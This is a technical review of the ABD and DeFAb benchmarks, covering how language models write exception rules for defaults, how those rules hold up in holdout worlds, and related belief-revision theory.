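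In one skeptical problem, the planted rule for the default "P(x), so ∃y R(x, y)" requires 21 abnormal objects in total, while nine of the language models that Batzoglou tested found a rule that requires 7. A difference of 14 would stay within the limit of one extra object per world only if the problem had at least 14 worlds, and skeptical problems have six on average. The planted rule is therefore a poor standard of comparison for that problem, and the lower bound is safer.

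The generator then tries to rule out shortcuts. For each problem it collects up to 30 competing rules, including simple formulas, common wrong answers from earlier tests of models, and slight variations on the planted rule. A competitor remains if it is valid in all the worlds so far and its total cost is within a small margin, typically 2, of the planted rule's. As long as any competitor remains, the generator adds a world that makes at least one of them invalid or pushes its total cost outside that margin.

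In the bird example, let Swims(x) ∧ ¬Duck(x) be the planted rule and Swims(x) the competitor. In the original world, the planted rule requires 2 abnormalities and the competitor requires 3, so the competitor survives. If we add a world with a penguin that cannot fly and a duck that can, the planted rule marks only the penguin as abnormal, while the competitor marks both birds. The totals become 3 and 5, and this difference of 2 reaches the margin, so the competitor is eliminated.

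The generator discards a problem if competitors remain when it reaches its maximum number of worlds, typically 12 to 15, or if any of about 40 very simple formulas has a lower cost than the planted rule. INDUCTION, where all facts are known, uses a similar method in which each new world must rule out at least one remaining hypothesis from a fixed pool of about 1,500.

The worlds in a problem can be less varied than their number suggests. In the sample problem for the skeptical setting, four of the five worlds agree on every fact they share. These four could be a single world of ten objects, with a different set of ten R and S facts hidden each time. A rule that works in one of them is likely to work in the others, so the five worlds give much less evidence than five independent worlds would.

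Each problem therefore also has five holdout worlds, which the solver never sees. The generator draws them with the same settings as the worlds shown and rejects exact copies of those worlds. The planted rule must be valid in the holdout worlds, with a cost and a gap in the range found in the worlds shown. The generator does not select holdout worlds to defeat competing rules, so a shortcut that the extra worlds were designed to expose may well be valid in the holdout worlds.

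The holdout test favors the planted rule, because the generator accepts only worlds that suit it. A solver may find a different rule that assumes fewer abnormalities in the worlds shown but fails in the holdout worlds. The rule that marks every covered object as abnormal cannot fail there, but it assumes many abnormalities in every world.

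## How language models traded validity against parsimony

Batzoglou gave the ABD problems to eleven language models, in the versions available between January and March 2026, and published the results that July in the proceedings of a Lisbon conference on knowledge representation. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no worked examples and no solver to check a draft. It had to return a single exception rule as a formula in a fixed notation.

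The instructions put marking fewer objects abnormal ahead of keeping the formula short, so a model that accepted a much longer formula to mark one object fewer was following them. The sample instructions also mention that the rule will be tested on holdout worlds, but they do not rank this against the other goals.

About 22% of all answers were well-formed formulas that were invalid in at least one of the worlds shown. Another 3% could not be read as formulas. In 1% of cases the only mistake was one or two missing parentheses at the end, which the checking program added. Most wrong answers therefore came from errors in reasoning rather than notation.

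### Six models and a copied condition

The table compares six of the eleven models: Opus-4.6 (Anthropic), Grok-4.1-fast (xAI), DeepSeek-Reasoner (DeepSeek), Kimi-K2-thinking (Moonshot AI), and GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o (both OpenAI). A rule counts as valid only if it is valid in all the worlds concerned. The gap is the average number of surplus abnormal objects per world, calculated over the rules that were valid in the worlds shown.

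| Exception rules from | Valid in the worlds shown | Valid in the holdout worlds | Valid in the holdout worlds, among rules valid in those shown | Gap per world shown | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 99% | 62% | 63% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 84% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 28% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
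| Kimi-K2-thinking | 72% | 65% | 90% | 1.84 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 19% | 74% | 3.04 | 6.9 |
| copying the default's condition | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported | 2 or 8 |

The last row gives the score of a simple solver, not a language model, that always copies the default's own condition. As we saw, that answer is valid in every world.

Opus-4.6 almost always found a valid rule. The observations required about 1.3 abnormal objects per world on average, and its rules assumed about one more. This was the smallest excess among the five models that found valid rules for more than 90% of problems. More than a third of Opus-4.6's valid rules failed in at least one holdout world.

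GPT-5.4 came much closer to the minimum, averaging less than half a surplus object per world. With all facts known, its gap was only 0.13, but its formulas averaged 106 nodes there, and only 18% of its answers were valid in the holdout worlds. A formula that large can work case by case, with one clause describing the circumstances of an abnormal object in the first world, another describing one in the second, and so on. Such clauses are easy to find because almost every object in a small random world has some distinguishing feature. In a new world, the objects that violate the default have different features, so no clause covers them and the default leads to false conclusions about them.

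Grok-4.1-fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote short rules that marked about 1.5 surplus objects per world and were valid in the holdout worlds on about 80% of problems. Kimi-K2-thinking often failed to find a valid rule, but 90% of its valid rules also worked in the holdout worlds. Its valid rules had a larger gap than those of any other model that was valid on more than half of the problems.

### How much the short rules found out

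A short rule that still works in new worlds may reflect a real connection between the predicates, or it may mark so many objects as abnormal that it cannot miss a violator. A rule that copies the default's condition is the extreme case, because it marks every object the default applies to. The condition has 8 nodes for five of the seven defaults, as in ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)), and 2 nodes for the other two, where it is just P(x).

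When a rule had to work for only some completion of the missing facts, the valid rules from Grok-4.1-fast averaged 9.0 nodes and those from DeepSeek-Reasoner 9.4. All the defaults in that setting have conditions of 8 nodes, which suggests that many of the answers were the condition itself or something equally crude. This is a guess, because Batzoglou does not report how many were, but worked examples from the benchmark support it. Both of the following problems use the default that an object with an R-successor that is P normally has an S-successor that is Q.

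| Problem | Model | Exception rule | Objects marked in the worlds shown | Result in the five holdout worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all facts known, 10 worlds | Opus-4.6 | the condition | 34 | valid, marks 25 |
| all facts known, 10 worlds | Gemini-3 | exactly one R-successor is P | 30 | invalid in three |
| some completion, 8 worlds | GPT-4o | the condition | 22 | valid, marks 23 |
| some completion, 8 worlds | Gemini-3 | the condition, and x is not P | 17 | invalid in all five |

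In both problems, the condition is the rule that was valid in the holdout worlds. GPT-4o, one of the two weakest models overall, gave a more robust answer than Google's Gemini-3 by abandoning the default. Gemini-3 saved five marks by relying on the fact that no violator in the worlds shown was P, but every holdout world contained a violator that was P.

A model can therefore achieve high holdout validity through caution as well as through understanding. To distinguish the two, we would need the average gap of the copied condition as a baseline. In these two problems, that gap was 2.2 and 1.5 surplus objects per world. If those figures are typical, Grok-4.1-fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner improved little on copying, with gaps of 1.69 and 1.54 in the setting with some completion. Opus-4.6 clearly did better, with a gap of 1.02, but its holdout validity in that setting was only 51%.

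### Two ways to fail in a new world

A rule can fail in a new world by leaving a violator unmarked, which makes it invalid, or by marking objects that are not violators, which widens its gap. Batzoglou concludes that the main failure depends on the setting. When all facts are known, or when a rule has to work for only one completion, rules mostly stay valid but mark about one more surplus object per world than before. When a rule must work for every completion, many rules become invalid, and those that stay valid mark almost the same number of objects as before.

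For each setting, the next table gives the share of problems on which the rule was valid in the worlds shown and in the holdout worlds. The figure in brackets is the change in the gap, counting only rules valid in both sets of worlds.

| Model | All facts known | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 100% to 87% (+1.34) | 98% to 51% (+0.92) | 99% to 49% (+0.25) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 96% to 88% (+1.27) | 95% to 85% (+1.14) | 96% to 69% (−0.02) |
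| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% to 85% (+1.42) | 96% to 85% (+1.11) | 96% to 70% (+0.09) |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 60% to 58% (+1.45) | 73% to 66% (+1.16) | 83% to 71% (+0.10) |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% to 18% (+0.68) | 86% to 25% (+0.96) | 94% to 33% (+0.04) |

The three models with the shortest rules fit Batzoglou's description. Opus-4.6 fits it less well, because it lost almost as much validity with some completion as with every completion. GPT-5.4 lost most of its validity in all three settings, and the most where all facts were known.

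The division is also less clear when the answers of all eleven models are counted together. With all facts known, 357 rules were valid in the worlds shown but not in the holdout worlds, compared with 583 with some completion and 571 with every completion. The rules that stayed valid but gained more than two surplus objects per world numbered 292, 183 and 73, in the same order. Invalidity was therefore the more common failure in every setting, although the cut-off of two objects is arbitrary and a lower one would count more rules as gaining too many objects. The failures were worst when the rule had to work for every completion. In that setting, 332 of the 571 rules that became invalid failed in at least three of the five holdout worlds, compared with 121 of 357 with all facts known.

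#### Why the gap grows

Batzoglou attributes the growing gap to overfitting, meaning that the rules fit accidental features of the worlds shown. The copied condition casts doubt on this as a full explanation, because it comes from the theory, not from the worlds, and so cannot overfit them. Yet it marked more objects per world in the holdout worlds than in the worlds shown, 5.0 against 3.4 in the first problem above and 4.6 against 2.8 in the second. The number of unavoidable exceptions is nearly the same in both sets, averaging 1.27 per world in the worlds shown and 1.33 in the holdout worlds when all facts are known. In those two problems, at least, the holdout worlds contained more non-violators that the default covers, so any broad rule would have marked more objects there.

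Overfitting was probably not the main cause of the growth in the gap. If it were, we would expect the gap to grow more for longer rules. With all facts known, the gap grew by 1.3 to 1.9 objects per world for rules under 15 nodes, depending on the model, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 for rules with 15 to 29 nodes. The long rules did overfit, but this mostly made them invalid, and the average excludes invalid rules.

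#### Why validity breaks when every completion counts

When a rule must work for every completion, each unknown fact gives it another way to fail. Batzoglou suggests that this requirement keeps rules parsimonious but makes validity harder to preserve.

A simpler explanation is that the models had less evidence. The problems in this setting show six worlds on average, compared with nine when all facts are known, and in the sample problem four of the five worlds are nearly identical. A rule can fit six similar worlds by accident more easily than nine different ones. This would also explain why several models' rules were valid in the shown worlds more often in this setting than in the other two, even though its requirement is the strictest. These models include GPT-5.2 (100%, compared with 85% when all facts are known) and Kimi-K2-thinking (83%, compared with 60%). The benchmark changes the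 strictness of the requirement and the number of worlds together, and it also uses two extra defaults in this setting, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

### Short rules and long rules

Batzoglou compared rules on problems where several models gave valid ones. Of the rules no longer than the planted rule, 85% were also valid in the holdout worlds, compared with 28% of the longer rules. Without comparing rules for the same problems, the longer ones might look worse only because they came from harder problems.

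The same pattern appears within individual models. The table gives the share of rules that stayed valid in the holdout worlds, as a range over nine models. It excludes GPT-4o and the open model Hermes4, which gave too few valid answers.

| Formula size | All facts known | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 | 89% to 100% | 78% to 95% | 67% to 97% |
| 15 to 29 | 57% to 77% | 17% to 70% | 6% to 31% |
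| 30 or more | 15% to 100% | 0% to 27% | 0% to 33% |

The wide range at the bottom left comes from models such as Gemini-3.1 and Grok-4.1-fast, whose valid rules averaged under 13 nodes in that setting, so they cannot have written many rules this long. GPT-5.4 is more informative because it wrote many. Its rules of under 15 nodes, when all facts were known, were valid in the holdout worlds every time. Its rules of 30 nodes or more stayed valid 15% of the time. Its holdout score was poor because it usually wrote long rules, and its short rules were about as reliable as those of other models.

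The shortest group includes the copied condition, which can never fail, and some of the 85% must be rules of this kind. The result therefore does not confirm that simpler explanations are truer. Longer valid rules also tend to mark fewer objects, because they usually got longer by excluding objects, and each exclusion may leave out a violator in a new world.

In the companion benchmark INDUCTION, marking too many objects makes an answer wrong, and no all-purpose answer exists. Batzoglou compared correct formulas for the same problem, excluding exact copies of the planted one. Compact formulas matched the labels in 87% of holdout worlds, while bloated ones, those more than 25 nodes longer than the planted formula, matched them in 12.5%. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 93% of holdout worlds when they were at most one node longer than the planted formula and 25% when they were longer than that. So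 longer formulas fail more often even when correct answers cannot overmark. But the comparison also favors short formulas because the planted formula supplies the holdout labels and is itself short. A compact answer will often be the planted formula written differently.

A rule's length and the number of objects it marks abnormal still don't determine whether it will hold in new worlds. The rule quoted earlier as an example of a good answer, which marks x if x is P, has an R-successor, and has only R-successors that are P, came from Opus-4.6 and has 18 nodes. For the same problem, GPT-5.2 gave a 19-node rule that marks x if x has exactly one R-successor and that successor is P. Both rules marked the smallest possible number of objects, but GPT-5.2's failed in one of the five holdout worlds. The worlds shown gave no reason to prefer Opus-4.6's rule, and the one-node difference in length was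 too small to be a useful guide.

### What the gap does not measure

The gap is measured only on valid rules, so a model could in principle lower its average by failing on the hard problems. To check whether this explains GPT-5.4's lead, we can replace each of its invalid answers with the copied condition and assume that the condition has a gap of 2 per world, near the upper of the two known figures. GPT-5.4's average gap then rises from 0.42 to about 0.65, while Opus-4.6's stays at about 1.06. GPT-5.4 therefore did find rules with fewer exceptions for the worlds it saw.

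The selection matters much more in the holdout worlds. GPT-5.4's gap grows the least of all the models, by 0.56 per world, but this figure covers only 145 rules out of 600 answers. It excludes rules that fail outright, so it can look good because most of the rules are missing.

GPT-5.4 often reached the lower bound, although a single rule may be unable to reach it on some problems. With all facts known, the median gap of its valid rules was zero, so at least half of its 149 valid rules there matched the bound exactly. A long rule can therefore reach the bound on many problems. The scores don't show whether a short rule could, and the surplus of the other models may partly result from their shorter rules.

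The planted rule is a second baseline, since it is at least a single rule that works. Opus-4.6 marked 0.51 more objects per world as abnormal than the planted rule did, Grok-4.1-fast 0.98 more, DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.00 more and Kimi-K2-thinking 1.30 more. GPT-5.4 marked 0.12 fewer. In the two settings other than "every completion", it marked fewer objects than the planted rule in 57% of its valid answers, and its formulas on those problems averaged 90 nodes.

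However, the planted rule is sometimes easy to beat. When the default was that P objects normally have an R-successor, nine of the eleven models beat the planted rule by an average of 0.6 to 1.0 objects per world.

#### Whether the long formulas answer the instructions

GPT-5.2's formulas in ABD averaged 22 nodes, and those of its successor GPT-5.4 were three times as long. In INDUCTION, by contrast, the share of answers that were correct but bloated fell from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 11.5% for GPT-5.4 when all facts were known, while overall accuracy stayed the same. INDUCTION has no abnormal objects to count, so lengthening a formula that already fits the labels gains nothing. In ABD, a longer formula can reduce the number of abnormal objects, and under the instructions reducing that number takes priority over keeping the formula short.

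This suggests that GPT-5.4 pursued the stated objective more effectively than the other models but lost validity in new worlds as a result. The low scores for holdout validity partly reflect what the models were asked to do. Batzoglou used only one set of instructions, so we can't tell how the models would have behaved if the instructions had put holdout validity first.

#### The worlds and the sample

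Case-splitting would be harder in larger worlds, because a description that fits only one object out of ten would probably fit many out of a thousand. Batzoglou chose small worlds so that the solver could check every answer exactly, and reports formula size and holdout results to reveal case-splitting.

Because the generator did not select the holdout worlds to defeat shortcuts, a model's holdout validity can exceed its validity in the worlds shown. Hermes4 was valid on 2.3% of problems in the worlds shown and on 3.0% in the holdout worlds. Holdout validity probably somewhat overstates every model's performance, so GPT-5.4's 25% is probably a worse result than it appears.

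Some of the percentages are also based on fewer than 600 problems. The counts of valid answers imply that Grok-4.1-fast has results for 538 problems and that five other models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5.2, have results for about 565. Grok-4.1-fast gave 512 valid answers, which is 95% of 538 but 85% of 600. The five models are missing almost the same number of results, so the most likely explanation is that they never received some of the problems. In that case the percentages are fair, but the models were not all tested on the same problems.

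Batzoglou estimated the uncertainty by resampling the problems 2,000 times, and advises treating Opus-4.6, Gemini-3.1, Grok-4.1-fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner as nearly tied on holdout validity. This seems too cautious for Opus-4.6 and Grok-4.1-fast, which scored 62% and 82%. With more than 500 problems each, chance alone would shift either score by about 2 percentage points. The problems share a few defaults and templates, so the real uncertainty is larger, but probably not as large as the 20-point gap. Grok-4.1-fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner, at 82% and 81%, are effectively tied.

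### Solvers and later models

ABD compares language models only with each other and with the two yardsticks. Batzoglou notes that existing programs for learning logical rules could attempt the problems, but did not run any. Such a program could search for the lowest-cost rule under 15 nodes, which would show how much of the surplus in the short rules was avoidable.

Batzoglou did run such programs for INDUCTION, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The general search used the solver Z3, and a second search was built for problems in which all facts are known. Of the benchmark's two other kinds of problem, one includes worlds whose labels the formula must not match exactly. The other leaves out some facts, and the formula must fit at least one way of filling them in.

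| Solver | All facts known | Labels to avoid | Some completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| general search with Z3 | 49% | 82% | 100% |
| specialised search with Z3 | 66% | not run | not run |
| best language model in each column | 51% (Grok 4) | 82.5% (GPT-5.2) | 93.5% (GPT-5.4) |

The general search roughly matched the best language model on two kinds of problem and beat it on the third. The specialised search beat every model on the problems where all facts are known, though it was designed around the types of formula common there. A search of this kind should carry over to ABD, where a program can compute the violators directly when all the facts are known. The search may be slower there because it would have to weigh cost against length instead of matching labels.

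Nobody seems to have published ABD results for models released after March 2026, so the scores describe models that their developers have since replaced. The nearest evidence is from INDUCTION, which Batzoglou ran on three later models. On problems with all facts known, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 34%, against 18% for Gemini 3.1, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 28%, against 10% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, but Grok 4.3 solved 14%, against 51% for Grok 4. All three later models wrote few bloated formulas. Newer models therefore don't always score higher, and predicting their ABD results would also require guessing how each one trades cost against formula length.

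## How far an exception should reach

In ABD, GPT-5.4's rules came closest to the smallest possible number of exceptions but usually failed in new worlds. The number of exceptions is separate from their reach. For example, suppose a world contains four birds, two of them penguins, and all four fly by default. We see that one penguin does not fly.

Making an exception of that penguin alone assumes the least abnormality and would be the result of circumscription. The theory then still wrongly predicts that the other penguin flies. An exception for all birds corrects the predictions about both penguins but gives up sound predictions about the other two birds. We want an exception that covers just the two penguins, although this assumes one more abnormality than the observation requires.

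*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026; current version October 2026) uses this example to introduce a collection of problems in which language models complete or revise a theory. A program then computes what the revised theory predicts.

### Rules, defeaters and priorities

DeFAb's theories are in defeasible logic, a non-monotonic logic that the philosopher Donald Nute developed. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, give the version that DeFAb uses. A theory has five kinds of parts:

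| Part | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| fact | Tweety is an emu | beyond dispute |
| strict rule (→) | emus are birds | its conclusion is as certain as its conditions |
| default rule (⇒) | birds fly | supports its conclusion unless evidence at least as strong opposes it |
| defeater (⤳) | heavy animals might not fly | can block a conclusion but never supports one |
| priority (>) | the rule that birds with broken wings do not fly beats the rule that birds fly | settles a conflict between rules with opposite conclusions |

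A defeater such as Heavy(x) ⤳ ¬Flies(x) has the same effect as an exception rule that marks heavy birds with Ab.

A conclusion q holds if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, we can still prove it by default if three things are true:

1. We have proved all the conditions of some strict or default rule for q.
2. The facts and strict rules do not prove ¬q.
3. Every rule for ¬q, including defeaters, either has a condition that we have shown to be unprovable or loses to a stronger rule for q whose conditions we have proved.

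Unless one of the rules about birds and broken wings has priority over the other, neither conclusion about whether an injured bird flies passes the third test, so we draw neither. If the rule about broken wings has priority, we conclude that the bird does not fly.

Different rules for q may defeat different rules against it. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, the platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to call it a mammal. It also lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons not to. The monotreme rule defeats the egg rule and the fur rule defeats the bill rule, so the platypus is a mammal, although no single rule defeats both opposing rules.

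The logic gives one set of conclusions instead of several extensions, so its conclusions can be computed quickly. A program called Deimos can answer questions about theories with hundreds of thousands of default rules. Antoniou and colleagues show how to remove facts, defeaters and priorities from a theory without changing its conclusions in the original vocabulary, so defeaters are convenient but add no expressive power.

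### Tasks with a missing piece

Cooper and colleagues build their theories from the Gene Ontology, a curated catalogue of what gene products do, then remove one piece from each theory and ask for a replacement. The first version of the paper illustrates the three levels with a grizzly, a black bear and a polar bear. Bears hibernate by default, and a defeater blocks this conclusion for arctic bears that hunt seals.

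- At level 1, the missing piece is a fact. Without "the grizzly is a bear", the theory no longer predicts that the grizzly hibernates. Adding that it is a mammal does not help, because the default is about bears.
- At level 2, the missing piece is a rule, such as "bears hibernate".
- At level 3, the missing piece is the defeater. The theory now predicts that the polar bear hibernates, but the polar bear is active in winter, so the solver must write an exception.

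For level 3, let D⁻ be the theory without the defeater, q the challenged prediction, and D_h the theory after the solver adds its exception h. E(D) is the set of everything that theory D predicts about particular cases. The exception must have a permitted form and meet two conditions:

- Resolution: q is not in E(D_h).
- Preservation: every other member of E(D⁻) is still in E(D_h).

This is consistency-based explanation, because the solver need not make the theory predict that the polar bear stays awake. Cooper and colleagues also keep the observation out of the theory. Adding it as a fact would block the prediction by the second test above and leave the solver with nothing to repair.

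An exception for all bears fails, because the theory would no longer predict that the grizzly and the black bear hibernate. An exception for arctic bears passes. An exception for the polar bear alone also passes, because the theory contains no other arctic bear for which the two exceptions would give different predictions.

The preservation condition can be impossible to satisfy when other predictions depend on the challenged one. If the theory also contained the default that hibernating animals dig dens, withdrawing the prediction that the polar bear hibernates would also withdraw the prediction that it digs a den, so the condition would reject every possible exception. No released task can have this form, because each comes with at least one answer that passes.

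### Cases that must change too

Cooper and colleagues propose a stronger condition to test the reach of an exception. It adds transfer, meaning that certain other predictions must disappear along with the challenged one. In their example, three gene products, e1, e2 and e3, all have some general function, and by default anything with that function also has a certain specific function. The specific function does not occur in the taxon, or group of organisms, that e1 and e2 come from, but it does occur in the taxon that e3 comes from. The solver learns only that the prediction about e1 is wrong.

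| The exception covers | Predictions withdrawn | Original condition | Stronger condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 alone | e1 | accepted | rejected, because e2 should also change |
| everything in the taxon of e1 and e2 | e1, e2 | rejected, because the prediction about e2 is lost | accepted |
| everything with the general function | e1, e2, e3 | rejected | rejected |

The original condition rejects the exception that reaches as far as it should, because it protects every prediction except the challenged one, and nothing in the task marks the prediction about e2 as doubtful. If e1 were the only member of its taxon in the theory, the first two exceptions would both satisfy the condition.

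We can write both conditions as one equation. Let W be the set of predictions that must go. An exception of a permitted form passes exactly when

E(D⁻) \ E(D_h) = W

where the left side is the set of predictions that the exception removes. Everything in W must disappear, and nothing else may. Under the original condition, W contains only q. Under the stronger condition, W also contains the transfer cases, so when there are any, no exception can pass both. W could also include predictions that depend on q, such as the polar bear's den. New predictions are allowed in either case.

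The equation does not determine what belongs in W. In the penguin example, Cooper and colleagues stipulate that the exception should cover penguins, and they acknowledge that one observation would not establish this. The observed penguin might have been injured, or all the birds on its island might be flightless.

For gene products, Cooper and colleagues plan to use the Gene Ontology's taxon constraints, which record where a function can and cannot occur. The exceptions therefore come from biologists, but they construct the defaults themselves. They require at least a quarter of the eligible gene products from permitted taxa to have the specific function on record, and at least half for a stricter subset. A quarter is a low threshold for a rule that is supposed to hold normally, though a missing record may only mean that nobody has studied the product.

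### Minimal change

The preservation condition resembles a principle from the theory of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. The standard model, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. To revise the set, the agent adds the new sentence and removes whatever it must to stay consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Given a choice, it should generally give up a belief about a single fact before a law of nature, because laws explain more. This is a reason to keep "birds fly" as a default after meeting a penguin, but it doesn't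 determine which birds to exempt.

Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that minimal change is not really what guides theories of belief revision. Suppose we believe that the penguins Tweety and Pablo both fly, and we learn that Tweety does not. A narrow revision keeps the belief that Pablo flies, while a wide revision leaves us with no opinion on whether he does. The narrow revision seems to change less, but it also adds the belief that Tweety does not fly and Pablo does, which we did not hold before and which the wide revision lacks.

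Rott proves that the same thing happens with any two different revisions of this kind. If one contains a sentence A that the other lacks, then:

- "Tweety does not fly, and A" is a new belief in the first revision but not in the second.
- "Tweety flies, or A" is an old belief that the second revision gives up and the first keeps.

Each revision therefore changes something that the other does not, so we cannot rank them by whether one's changes include all of the other's. To rank them, we need a further preference among beliefs or among situations.

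DeFAb avoids this result by considering only simple predictions about individual cases and ignoring new predictions. By this measure, an exception for one penguin changes less than an exception for two. But the measure always favours the narrower exception, so deciding which other cases should change requires other information.

AGM also fits defeasible rules poorly. Billington, Antoniou and colleagues (1999), in *Revising Nonmonotonic Theories*, define ways of revising theories in defeasible logic and find that some AGM requirements conflict with the logic's non-monotonic nature. For example, AGM requires us to keep all our beliefs when we learn something compatible with them. But if we know only that Tweety is a bird and then learn that she is a penguin, we should stop believing that she flies, even though the new fact contradicts nothing we believed about her.

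In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) keep the facts and rules fixed and change only the priorities. They have legal disputes in mind, because a citizen cannot change the law but can argue about which norm prevails. In their example, an immigrant applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him because of an article of the constitution, which ranks above ordinary law. His lawyer accepts the facts and both norms, and argues only that the 1992 law should prevail because it covers this situation specifically. If the court accepts a priority between the norms themselves, that priority also decides later cases to which both apply, so the exception cannot be limited to one applicant. Computing a theory's conclusions is fast, but they prove that revising those conclusions through priorities alone is NP-complete.

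### Results of the October evaluation

The October release contains 225,507 tasks, but only 123 are at level 3. Cooper and colleagues held out 336 tasks for evaluation, with 150 each at levels 1 and 2 and 36 at level 3. They gave these to six hosted language models in two prompt styles and collected 4,032 responses, each limited to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words).

Two models solved all 336 tasks in both styles. The other four failed 1,054 of 2,688 attempts. In 652 of these failures, the response contained no usable answer of the required kind, and in another 366 it reached the length limit. The remaining 36 were usable answers that failed to fix the prediction. About 98% of the four models' 1,670 usable answers were therefore correct.

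Some of the unusable answers may still reflect errors of reasoning. On a harder set of problems in the first version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had to answer without reasoning first. When asked to block the prediction that a bird called Opus flies, they tended to reply with the fact that Opus is a bird. The fact was well formed, but the task called for a rule, which suggests that the models misunderstood the task and not just its format.

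Cooper and colleagues recorded no case at level 3 in which a usable exception damaged other predictions. However, simple symbolic programs also solved all 336 tasks, so the tasks were too easy for this result to be encouraging. Each of the 3,144,222 rules in the release has a single fact about one entity as its condition. A solver can therefore repair a theory with an exception for the observed entity, without considering what that entity has in common with any other. This repair meets the preservation condition because an exception for one entity does not change predictions about the others.

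To check that the verifying program does catch exceptions that reach too far, Cooper and colleagues wrote some deliberately. If the challenged prediction is that gene product e has relation R to some c, the bad exception is

R(e, X) ⤳ ¬R(e, X)

for every X. To prove R(e, c) by default, we would first have to show that the defeater's condition is unprovable. But that condition is R(e, c) itself, so the proof can never succeed, and the challenged prediction disappears. So does every other default prediction that relates e to something by R. This exception removed the challenged prediction in all 36 level 3 tasks but destroyed protected predictions in 34, and the program rejected those 34. In the other two it destroyed nothing else. The probe shows that the program can detect excessive reach. It involved no model's answers, and the program has no corresponding way to detect an exception that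 reaches too little.

### The scores from June

In the first version of *DeFAb* (2026), published on 17 June, Cooper and colleagues reached a very different conclusion, that language models could not reliably revise beliefs. The abstract reported that a logic program solved every problem in under 50 microseconds, while the best language model scored 65% at best and 23.5% under the worst of four ways of presenting the problems.

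The 65% is an average over two prompt styles for the 35 level 3 tasks:

| Model | Asked to answer directly | Asked to reason step by step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 37.1% | 92.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.8% | 27.6% | 14.2% |

The prompt style changed the scores of two of the models by more than 55 percentage points. When Cooper and colleagues also required a fixed output format, Kimi-K2.5's score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 28% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 9% to zero because 97% of its answers were unreadable.

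A more serious flaw in the 23.5% figure is that the program that converted English answers back into logic was unreliable. The four presentations ranged from ordinary English to pure logical notation. All four models scored between 15% and 22% on the English version and between 73% and 94% on the other three. When given correct answers written in English, the program recovered 34% of those about biology, 12% of those about materials and none of those about law. A perfect solver that phrased its answers the same way would therefore have scored about 15% on average. The June version acknowledges this loss but still counts the low English scores as evidence against the models.

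In June, Cooper and colleagues reported that the four models averaged 42% on level 3 problems in logical notation when the vocabulary was real and 22% when it was replaced with invented words. With real vocabulary, a model can use prior information about polar bears, for example, to determine how far an exception should reach without inferring it from the theory. Unfamiliar words may also make a problem harder to follow.

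The October release uses only the Gene Ontology, whereas the June problems came from many sources, and the main June set covered biology, law and materials. The scoring also changed. In June, a level 2 answer had to match the one rule that Cooper and colleagues had removed. In the bear example, "mammals hibernate" counted as too broad, even though it gives the same predictions as "bears hibernate", because the theory contains no other mammals. The October version judges an answer by its consequences, so more than one rule can be correct. The rise from 65% to perfect scores therefore does not measure the models' progress, and the June figures are now mainly of historical interest.

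### The planned test

As of 26 October 2026, the problems that include transfer cases were still under development. In the planned version, the solver will see one challenged prediction and facts about several other entities, but will not be told which of their predictions should also change. It may write one exception with a single condition, such as membership of a taxon. This limit lets Cooper and colleagues list every valid answer in advance and calculate how often random guessing would succeed. It also makes the task easier than the general problem, because the solver decides how far the exception reaches by picking from a short list of conditions.

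Before they give the problems to any model, a symbolic search must solve each one using only the facts that the solver sees. Otherwise, the right reach for an exception might depend on information that only the problem's author has. They also plan to hold out a fifth of the taxon classes from training. Because an exception learned from one taxon may happen to work for another, they will compare all valid answers for the training and held-out classes, not just the reference answers.

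They have designed two studies of these problems but have not yet reported results. One would compare models trained on exceptions that the verifying program accepted with models trained on matched exceptions that it rejected. The other would let models revise their answers, with and without being shown which predictions their exception had changed, under the same limits on the number of calls and output length.

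## Tests of defaults and simplicity in ordinary language

ABD and DeFAb both require a solver to give up a conclusion when a case turns out to be an exception, and to account for the exceptions without assuming too much. Other researchers have tested these two abilities separately, with questions in ordinary English.

### Lifschitz's heavy blocks

Vladimir Lifschitz wrote the first well-known questions of this kind to test logics rather than language models. Several formal systems for defaults existed by the late 1980s, but, as Elio and Pelletier (1993) recall in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, researchers did not agree on which conclusions were correct. *Benchmark problems for formal nonmonotonic reasoning* (Lifschitz, 1988) listed problems with the answers that any such system was supposed to give. Several of the problems concern blocks and a table.

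| Problem | What we know | Expected conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| basic default | Blocks A and B are heavy. Heavy blocks are normally on the table. A is not on the table. | B is on the table. |
| unknown exception | Blocks A, B and C are heavy. Heavy blocks are normally on the table. At least one of A and B is not on the table. | C is on the table, and exactly one of A and B is not. |
| conflicting sources | Jack says that block A is not on the table. Mary says that it is. Mary is more reliable than Jack. | A is on the table. |

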